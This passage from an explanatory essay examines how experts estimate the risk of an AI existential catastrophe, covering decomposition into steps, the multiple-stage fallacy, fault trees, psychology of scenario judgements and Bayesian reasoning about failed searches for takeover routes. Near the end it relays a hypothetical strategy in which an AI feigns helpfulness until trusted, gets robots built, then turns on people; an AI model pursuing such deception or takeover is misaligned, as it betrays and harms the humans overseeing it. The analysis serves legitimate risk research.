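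Cappelen and colleagues consider the 10% figures unreasonably confident. A ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who each gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources or resist control. Detection would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small risks accumulate. A 0.05% annual chance of a fatal lapse becomes a chance of about 63% over 2,000 years.

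They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful would need to be more than 75% confident in the last two stories to put the risk below 5%, since 20% × 25% = 5%. They regard this as a strong commitment, but many optimists would accept it readily, and at 95% confidence the risk falls to 1%. The calculation makes an optimist's view explicit but does not show that it is wrong.

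This 5% also measures something different from Carlsmith's. It covers a few thousand years instead of about fifty. It includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes cases in which AI rules politically and people remain largely free in their personal lives.

Success in one story can make success in another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. An analyst who raised the probability of successful detection but left the probability of a ban unchanged would miss this effect.

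The result also depends on how many stories the analyst includes. Cappelen and colleagues mention several others, including a lasting stalemate between hostile AIs, but treat them as special cases of the four. If the analyst counted one of them as a separate story and gave it an even chance of success when the rest have failed, the result would halve from 6% to 3%.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

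In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to pass and given each a 50% chance, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then gave him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses the case to argue that people should not estimate probabilities by multiplying the chances of successive stages at all.

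His main objection is that people judge each step as things look today, when they should assume that all the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose Trump was either a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 30% chance, and that the chance of his being strong was one in three. From the perspective of August 2015, each stage has an even chance:

⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.5.

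But the chance of passing all six is

⅓ × 0.9⁶ + ⅔ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 18%,

more than ten times the 1.6%. Once he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 79%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should make this adjustment tend to make it too small, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

The fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument assumes that AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage. In that world, developers have probably ignored warnings and safety methods have failed, so people's chances of regaining control are worse than they look now. Carlsmith says he took this into account, but nobody can check whether his 40% estimate is high enough.

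Yudkowsky also objects that people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Even assigning 99% to each of ten practically certain conditions, such as the universe continuing to exist, lowers an estimate by nearly a tenth.

Another fault he describes is leaving out alternative routes. Carlsmith accepts that this omission makes his figure a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points. For instance, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives. His numbers give a 13% chance that such systems are possible but the incentives are weak (65% × 20%). If that branch were as dangerous as the one with strong incentives, where the risk is 9.9%, it would add about 1.3 points.

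Soares has a deeper objection, to the structure of Carlsmith's estimate. He praises the report as clear and well reasoned, but he thinks catastrophe will happen unless many things go right. If catastrophe requires six steps that each have a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%, but if survival requires six such steps, the risk is 98.4%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains that the choice between these structures depends on beliefs about the world. Survival requires a long list of successes if any one of many developers could cause a catastrophe, but not if people can respond to problems in many ways as they appear.

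*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) defends multiplying the probabilities of steps, in reply to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had ridiculed Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future technology can revive people frozen after death. Kaufman answers that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and knew of only one route with a serious chance of success. He concedes that an early version had so many catch-all categories that failure for "other reasons" came to 75%, a problem he later corrected.

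Kaufman also points out that businesses use this method routinely. Suppose 5% of the people who see an online advertisement click on it, 20% of those choose a product and 40% of those pay. Then 0.4% of viewers become customers, and someone who guessed the total directly could easily be several times too high. The example supports multiplying rates that come from data, but no such data exists for an AI catastrophe.

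A long chain of steps should lower confidence when success at one step barely changes the chance of success at the next. A burglar with an even chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks will get through them all about once in a thousand attempts. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) describes an alleged basic error in which people fail to multiply the probabilities in such cases. But if the only doubt is whether the burglar has a master key, each lock still has an even chance of opening, and so do all ten together. Steps towards an AI catastrophe fall between these extremes. Knowing whether APS systems become affordable may be little help in predicting whether people could contain them, but knowing that people had failed to prevent $1 trillion of damage would help a good deal.

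The available evidence suggests that splitting the question into steps lowers people's estimates, but usually not by enough to explain the largest disagreements. When Bates asked respondents for the risk both directly and by steps, the direct answers averaged 23.2%, and multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Respondents answered both versions in one survey, so they may have tried to be consistent. One of Carlsmith's reviewers had expected a couple of percent and was surprised when the steps gave 0.4%. Even that fivefold difference is small compared with the gap between Thorstad and Soares, who disagree about AI itself.

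Using fewer steps may reduce this bias, but it can also hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This only weakly confirms the earlier estimate, because he admits he was used to thinking in six premises.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests that listing alternative routes to disaster can push an estimate the other way. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the true figure for each is 1%, that chance is under 10%. People who hesitate to assign any route less than 5% will exaggerate the risk more with each route they add.

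### Uncertainty about each step

Carlsmith's 5% comes from multiplying six single numbers, but people disagree widely about each of them. Bates simulated this disagreement with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study whether humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times.

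About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. The geometric mean, which averages the results on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6%. A low probability for one step greatly reduces the result because high probabilities for other steps can't offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a certain step leaves the total at 1.3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that the best estimate is about 1.6%.

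The first conclusion can be true without the second. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The geometric mean is 1.7%, but the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 15%, so anyone who offered bets at 1.7% should expect to lose money.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes the general point. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y.

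The covariance measures whether x and y tend to be high together. It is zero if they are independent, so more uncertainty about either one leaves the average product unchanged as long as the means of x and y stay the same. Adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's numbers lowered the median from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly moved the mean. If the estimate had been built from conditions for survival instead, more uncertainty would have made catastrophe look more likely. For the question about alien life, low results matter in themselves because they represent galaxies in which humanity is alone.

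The simulation also treats the steps as unrelated, which Bates acknowledges as a serious weakness. Suppose one person gives each of two steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random also produces totals of 9%, which neither of them believes, and lowers the average to 25%. Mixing lowers the average of a real survey in the same way if people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others.

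Bates's results are more useful for planning than as a new estimate. If the risk is probably small but might be very large, it is worth spending money to find out which, because expensive precautions may be sensible only if it is very large. Planning around a single figure of 15% would lead to the same moderate precautions in both cases.

### Event trees, fault trees and simulation

Engineers draw decompositions as trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward at each point where events could go either way. Carlsmith's argument follows one path through such a tree.

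A fault tree instead works backwards from a failure to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose a cooling system fails if both of its pumps break down, and each pump has a 1% chance of breaking down by itself. If the breakdowns are independent, the AND gate gives a 0.01% chance of failure. The system also fails if the pumps' shared power supply does, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. Including the power supply through an OR gate raises the total to about 0.11%, nearly all of it from the supply. An analyst who only multiplied the two pump probabilities would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

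Safeguards against AI could share a weakness in the same way, for example if developers had copies of one flawed model check each other. A fault tree can represent a shared weakness only if the analyst thinks of it, and people often don't notice when branches are missing.

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published quantitative models that apply these methods to the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. The modellers write a scenario and split it into quantities such as the number of attackers, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI assistance. Experts then judge how much AI would change each one, using AI systems' scores on relevant tests as a guide. A simulation draws repeatedly from the range of estimates for each quantity, much as insurers' models do for disasters, and produces a range for the total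 damage.

These models rest on firmer evidence than Carlsmith's estimate because they start from attacks that already happen. The experts still have to guess how well a test score predicts success against a defended system, and a simulation can't correct a mistake they all share. The total also covers only the scenarios the modellers wrote. Annual damage from cyberattacks is also not an existential risk, and getting from one to the other would require estimating the later steps in Carlsmith's chain, where his reviewers disagreed most.

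*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests that explicit models can help even opponents agree. It gives the example of a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations, including oil companies and environmental groups, accepted the same plan. AI risk is a harder case because two experts may give the same step probabilities of 15% and 80%, with no past cases to show which is closer.

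## How stories change people's probability judgements

An expert who gives one step of an AI catastrophe a 15% chance might have given 30% if someone had described the step differently. Psychologists study this effect by asking separate groups about the same event in different words. They usually don't know the event's true probability, but they can check whether the groups' answers are consistent with one another.

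### Details that raise an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

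The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, by the rule for chains of events, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as probable. The inconsistency is probably larger, because relations could also have been suspended without an invasion. If the second group thought half of all possible suspensions would involve an invasion, its answer would imply a probability of about 0.94% for a suspension from any cause, nearly seven times the first group's figure.

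Tversky and Kahneman found a smaller gap among 245 students in Canada. The average probability estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% among students asked instead about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

The AI Impacts survey may contain an accidental example. Its median probability estimate was twice as high for a catastrophe through loss of control as for one caused by AI advances in general. Rounding may be partly responsible, but naming a cause may also have made the catastrophe more believable.

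### Which answer is wrong?

The lower figure may be the mistaken one. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* imagines that an invasion of Poland was the only likely reason for a break in relations, and that no forecaster would have thought of it unprompted. The forecasters who read about the invasion would then have learned something relevant and been right to give a higher figure, while the others' figure would be too low because they had failed to imagine how a break could happen.

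Another reader illustrates the point with a number well over a hundred digits long. A person who hears only that one of its factors begins with a 2 can't easily check the claim, but a person who also hears the factor itself can do the division and become certain of both claims. The second person is right to be more confident, even though the second claim is more specific.

Tversky and Kahneman allow for this possibility, saying that people overestimate events that make a good story, underestimate those that don't, or do both. Another of their results fits the objection. They asked people how probable a 30% fall in American oil consumption was, either by itself or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The estimates averaged 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall with the price rise, a much smaller ratio than in the Polish case. They suggest that a large fall in consumption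 already makes people think of a price rise, so mentioning one adds less.

A lack of information can't explain every such error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Each student saw both questions, but 65% gave a higher figure for the second, which is impossible because everyone in the second group is also in the first.

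Tversky and Kahneman think the strong link between age and heart attacks pulled upwards the estimates of the students who made the error. To check whether these students had instead misread the second question as asking how common heart attacks are among men over 55, they put that question to a new group. The new group's average answer was 59%, while the students who had made the error had averaged 45%, so those students weren't simply answering the other question.

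A reader of a catastrophe scenario may find it very believable that an AI in control of the world's factories would defeat humanity, and let that raise their estimate for the whole story, including the part where the AI gets the factories. Judging each step separately makes this mistake easier to notice.

Two small changes to the heart attack question made the error much less common. Having students first estimate the percentage of men over 55 cut the error rate from 65% to 31%. Asking how many of 100 men fitted each description cut it to 25%, and the two changes together cut it to 11%. Survey organisers could make both changes by asking for the probability of each event before that of the combination, and by asking in how many of 100 possible futures the catastrophe happens. The second change may help less with existential risk, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

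Yudkowsky offers two other remedies for the Polish case. Forecasters could cut their estimate by a factor of at least four when they notice that a prediction joins two details with "and". They could also consider what might cause a suspension of relations before judging how likely one is. The first remedy lowers the estimate for the story, while the second raises the estimate for the suspension alone. Since the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong, the second seems safer, because it makes people look for reasons instead of applying a fixed reduction.

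Stories can also make people too optimistic. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A story in which developers test an AI, find its faults and correct them is easy to follow. Failure may instead come from any of dozens of separate mishaps, each too unlikely to seem worth a story. Tversky and Kahneman still think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to assess probabilities.

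### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even to someone who hasn't read a detailed story about it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning did.

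In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined result had come about, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it. A good scenario is supposed to persuade by explaining how each event leads to the next. If imagining the result has the same effect without the explanation, a change of mind after reading a scenario is weak evidence that its explanation is sound. But the experiments were small and could have missed a modest effect of explaining.

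*AI 2027* would suit a similar test, since its two endings begin from roughly the same premises. Researchers could give each ending to a different group and then ask both groups to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A large gap would show that readers' estimates depend heavily on which ending they have just pictured.

Imagining an event usually makes people judge it more likely, but can make them judge it less likely if it is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) reviews earlier experiments that found an increase. In one, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. In the paper's own experiment, people who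 tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms came to think they were less likely to catch it.

The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This often works, because common events tend to be easy to remember. But events can also be easy to imagine because they are vivid or familiar. If a workshop asks people to imagine a nuclear war and then a gradual loss of control over the economy, their estimate may rise for the war, which is easier to picture, and fall for the loss of control, although they have learned nothing new about either danger. This doesn't settle whether failing to imagine a catastrophe can ever be evidence against it.

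Working out what the disease would be like gave David Manheim's disease specialists reasons to take it seriously, but these results suggest that it may also have raised their estimates simply by making the disease easier to picture. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the two effects.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) argue in *Facts vs. Fears* that public discussion of an improbable hazard can also make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence shows. They cite the early debate about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Leading scientists drew attention to a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms, and soon regretted it. In an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". This is an anecdote, but it shows why researchers who publish a scenario as a warning can't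 assume that the public will treat it as a remote possibility.

### Causes missing from a list

An analyst who lists the routes to a catastrophe usually adds an entry for everything else. A 1978 experiment by the same three researchers, described in Slovic and colleagues' *Facts vs. Fears*, tested how well people use such an entry. They gave students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), plus a branch for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch.

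Some students saw a pruned tree with three of the six main branches missing. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". The researchers calculated that share by adding up what people who saw the full tree had assigned to the three branches. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

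| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches missing | "All other problems" in the full tree | In the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the second group about 28%. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the ignition and starting systems were left out of the diagram.

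Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Still, the mechanics left out more than half of it on a subject they dealt with every day, whereas experts on existential risk have never seen the failure they are trying to explain.

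In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore distort people's estimate of the total probability as well as how they divide it among causes. Survey respondents who are given three routes to human extinction may estimate a lower total risk than those who are given six.

People might have trusted the diagram, reasoning that an expert would not leave out anything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how believable the tree's supposed origin was, and found that trust accounted for none of the error. The main cause was that the missing problems did not come to mind. Problems that could fit under more than one heading added to the error, because people could assign them to a branch they saw instead of to "all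 other problems".

The correct shares in this experiment come from other people's answers, not from garage records. The full tree could also have omitted important causes, and the people who saw it would probably not have noticed either. An analyst who asks colleagues whether a list of catastrophes looks complete has the same problem.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of these effects. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

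P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's second assumption concerns an event H that divides into two parts, H₁ and H₂:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

"Homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming the parts of an event like this is called unpacking. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives two reasons why unpacking raises support. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it may draw their attention to ones they already knew about.

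Suppose a person's support is 5 for "an existential catastrophe this century" and 95 for "no existential catastrophe", so they judge the risk to be 5%. Replacing the first description with a list of pandemics, wars and AI failures might double its support to 10, which would raise the judged risk to 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%. Listing ways humanity could avoid a catastrophe instead might double the support for survival to 190, which would lower the judged risk to 5 ÷ 195, or about 2.6%. Neither list gives the person new evidence unless it contains something unfamiliar.

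By this reasoning, Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories could have made readers less worried if the paper had listed them without arguing against each one. The theory also suggests why Yudkowsky's opponents can complain about bias in the other direction. An author can unpack a catastrophe by dividing it into alternative routes, or unpack survival by listing all the points at which people could prevent the catastrophe.

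Unpacking can also push a set of probabilities above 100%. Take four equally supported outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and suppose a person judges each one separately against "something else". If the other three get only half their proper support when they are bundled together as "something else", each outcome has a judged probability of

1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 40%,

and the four add up to 160%.

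Koehler and colleagues tested this prediction with 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Participants read that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and learned of one course the student had taken. They then gave the probability of each major. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but for 108 of the 115 participants the total was higher.

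The total was higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation than when it was modern physics or French literature. The first two courses fit all four majors better, so people raised their estimate for each major without lowering the others enough to compensate. News about AI could have the same effect on estimates of existential risk. A more capable model might make both an AI takeover and an AI-designed pandemic look more likely. It isn't a mistake to raise both probabilities if the probability of survival falls to match. To detect a mistake, survey organisers would also have to ask for the probability that neither happens and check whether the total exceeds 100%.

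Expertise gives limited protection. According to Koehler and colleagues, other researchers found that physicians and options traders gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports a similar experiment in which experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged the likelihood of events at a client company. Splitting one possibility into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its judged likelihood.

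Support theory explains why the answers differ, but not which is more accurate. The unpacked estimate may be closer to the truth if people overlook real dangers when they hear only "human extinction", but further from it if they slightly exaggerate every danger on the list. For starting failures or deaths from heart disease, researchers can settle this by checking records. They can't do that for existential risk, so the safest use of the theory is to ask the question in both forms and treat the gap between the answers as a measure of how unstable the estimate is.

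### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Consultants sell such exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, reasoning that people who imagine more futures will be less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock ran one exercise on the Japanese economy and another on whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec's separatists wanted a referendum on independence.

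The experts' probabilities for the basic Canadian question added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then considered more specific branches, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility between the two sides. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities for these branches added up to 158% on average.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes normally forecast better, but the exercise affected them most, and their totals averaged 209%. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most vulnerable. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odd possibilities, which protected them here.

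Scaling probabilities down so that they add up to 100% doesn't restore a forecaster's original estimates. Suppose an expert first gave Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. After the exercise, the branches in which it breaks up add up to 60% and the others to 98%. Dividing by the total of 158% leaves a 38% chance of a break-up, nearly double the original figure, because the exercise inflated the break-up estimate by a larger factor. In Tetlock's study, the foxes' adjusted forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

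Caplan concludes that it is easy to make people too open-minded. The totals support him, since probabilities that add up to 158% or 209% are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The evidence about accuracy is weaker. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that raised people's estimates of a break-up was bound to make their forecasts look less accurate. The same exercise might have improved forecasts about the Soviet Union in 1988.

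Researchers who study existential risk tend to resemble foxes in taking strange possibilities seriously, because their subject requires it. An expert who has spent weeks developing ten routes to an AI catastrophe is in much the same position as a fox who has just worked through the branches for Canada, and the expert's total probability may be too high even if each route looks reasonable by itself. The expert would at least see the inconsistency after working through equally detailed branches in which nothing terrible happens and checking whether all the probabilities add up to 100%.

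### A randomised test of scenario training

Tetlock's exercises gave experts more branches to think about. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested whether people forecast better after learning how to use scenarios. Their team, which included Tetlock, was competing in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In the first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, about 45 minutes of probability training, or no training.

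Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock had seen. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters with scenario training did better than those with none, and those with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant.

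Scenario training helped mostly in the first week after a question opened. In that week, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training and 0.41 with scenario training (lower scores are better), while teams averaged 0.42 and 0.36. In the middle two weeks, the training changed scores by at most 0.01. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams, scoring 0.24 against 0.22, but teams with probability training still did better than untrained teams, scoring 0.19.

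A plausible reason is that thinking of more possibilities helps when people know little, and matters less once news reports have narrowed the possibilities. Questions about existential risk stay open for decades with little decisive news, so in this respect they resemble a tournament question in its first week. But forecasters in the tournament could also check how often governments fall or treaties collapse, and the advantage of probability training may depend on such records.

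The results don't contradict Tetlock's earlier findings, because the training included warnings against the errors that his exercises had produced. Both sets of findings together support looking for a base rate first, then using scenarios with checks on the total. In the tournament's second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

The questions were also much easier to score than questions about existential risk. A typical one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the forecasting programme needed questions with quick answers because its purpose was to help intelligence analysts. They deny that it was ever meant to assess the probability of rare and extreme events.

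Researchers have tested longer forecasts on other subjects. *Long range subjective probability* examines predictions from 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons. Some of these predictions could not be fully scored until 2022. The paper uses these subjects because they change slowly and have known antecedents. Forecasters could therefore learn from earlier wars, secessions and weapons programmes, but those estimating the risk of human extinction have no earlier case to study.

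## Whether failing to find a scenario should lower confidence

With no earlier extinction to study, people who doubt that AI could cause one often ask for a story instead. If nobody can describe a believable way for it to happen, they say, everyone should worry less. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a route to the catastrophe existed, competent people who searched for one would probably have found it.
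2. Competent people have searched and have not found one.
3. A route is therefore less likely to exist than it seemed before the search.

A route here means a chain of events that could happen, whether or not anyone ever sets it off. How strongly a failed search counts against there being a route depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. A woman who looks through a small drawer and doesn't see her keys can be nearly sure that they aren't there, but a glance around a cluttered garage would give her very little evidence either way.

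### What Bayes' rule implies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Let R mean that a route exists, and N that a search produces no convincing story. Then

P(R, given N) = P(R) × P(N, given R) ÷ [P(R) × P(N, given R) + P(not R) × P(N, given not R)].

Suppose a person starts by giving R a probability of 10%. Searchers sometimes come up with a convincing story that would never work, so suppose that if there is no route, they have a 70% chance of producing no story and a 30% chance of producing a mistaken one. If the search would miss a real route only 10% of the time, its failure lowers the person's estimate to

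(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 1.6%.

If the search would miss a real route 60% of the time, its failure lowers the estimate only to

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 8.7%.

With a miss rate of 70%, failing to find a route would be no evidence about whether one existed, because the searchers would fail equally often either way.

Under the same assumptions, a convincing story should raise the estimate to 25% if the miss rate is 10%, and to about 13% if the miss rate is 60%. To be consistent, a reader who became more worried after finding *AI 2027* convincing has to accept that if a serious attempt to write such a story had failed, that would have been a reason to worry at least slightly less.

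The standard for a convincing story also matters. The table uses made-up figures, again starting from 10%, to compare a loose standard, which only requires a story to avoid obvious contradictions, with a strict one, which requires the writer to show that every step is feasible.

| Standard | Chance of a story if a route exists | Chance of a story if none exists | Estimate after a story | Estimate after no story |
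|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Strict | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |

Almost anyone can come up with a scenario that meets the loose standard, so having one is little evidence of danger, but failing to find one would be surprising. The strict standard is so hard to meet that we should expect to fail even if the danger is real. A sceptic who demands proof of every step, doesn't get it, and then treats the risk as close to zero is reacting as if no one could offer even a loose scenario.

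### Who is searching, and where

The first premise is more likely to hold for some dangers than for others. Specialists who look for ways terrorists might engineer a pandemic probably know at least as much as the terrorists. But if the danger is a superhuman AI, the searchers are trying to guess the plans of an agent far more capable than they are. *Takeover Not Required*, one author's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, compares people in this position to dogs. A dog with an upset stomach would never think of antibiotics derived from an Amazonian fungus or scalpels made of German steel, but that is no evidence that a vet couldn't use them to treat it.

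A search for scenarios is more informative when it reveals a limit that would constrain any agent. Engineers can reject every perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has drawn, because conservation of energy rules them out. Searches for routes to extinction are most useful when researchers look for such limits as well as for scenarios.

Many failed searches are better evidence than one, but only if the searchers consider different possibilities. Under the assumptions by which one failure lowered the probability from 10% to 8.7%, ten independent failures would lower it to about 2.3%. If ten teams have all read the same books and check the same weapons, the last nine failures add almost no evidence.

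Searchers may also keep quiet, since anyone who found a workable way to kill everybody would have good reason not to publish it. Suppose a search would miss a real route 10% of the time, and would turn up a mistaken one 30% of the time when no real route exists. Suppose also that half of the people who find either kind tell nobody. The public then hears of no route 55% of the time if a real one exists and 85% of the time if none does. Hearing of none lowers the estimated probability that a real route exists from 10% to 6.7%, compared with 1.6% if everyone published.

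People tend to judge an event less likely when they have trouble picturing it, so the searchers' own reactions are an unreliable guide to how much failing to find a scenario should lower confidence.

### A dispute about missing plans

Two readers debated this question in 2022 in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One of them, a sceptic, argued that people who can't even roughly sketch a workable strategy for the AI should become less confident that one exists. The sceptic reasoned that there might be no good plan for the AI to find, however intelligent it is, and that its best option might be a gamble with a 10% chance of success.

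The sceptic then worked backwards from the AI's victory. With everyone dead, the AI would still need electricity, so before the last people died it would need robots that could mine coal or do similar work. It might also have to hurry, because a rival AI could destroy it first. Persuading people to build enough robots quickly, without arousing suspicion, looked risky.

The other reader had worked in computer security and was confident that an expert could break into Apple's Safari browser, but couldn't say how. A security specialist can likewise say that a messaging program of 100,000 lines contains a serious flaw without knowing where it is. Human psychology, the economy and the police are far more complicated than any program, so this reader expected human society to have a fatal flaw that nobody could yet describe.

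The sceptic's principle follows from Bayes' rule unless the search had no chance of succeeding. The software comparison shows that people can have good grounds for believing a flaw exists without being able to name it, but this doesn't refute the principle. In software, specialists have repeatedly found serious flaws in large programs that earlier specialists had checked, so the next large program probably has some too. Society also has a record of successful frauds, coups and propaganda, but none of them let anyone kill everybody. Similarly, most software flaws don't give an intruder complete control, which the comparison requires.

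When the sceptic persisted, the security worker sketched a strategy. The AI could do useful things, such as curing cancer, until people willingly put it in charge and built its robots, and turn on them only when it no longer needed them. The sceptic replied that this would give people years of warning, since nobody could miss robots able to replace human miners, and that an AI that rushed might expose itself and end up in a decades-long stalemate. Their disagreement had shifted from whether a strategy existed to how much warning it would give. The sceptic also thought that even a 10% chance of losing was a serious danger, so the lack of a plan had never been a reason to dismiss the risk entirely.

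### Predicting the winner without the moves

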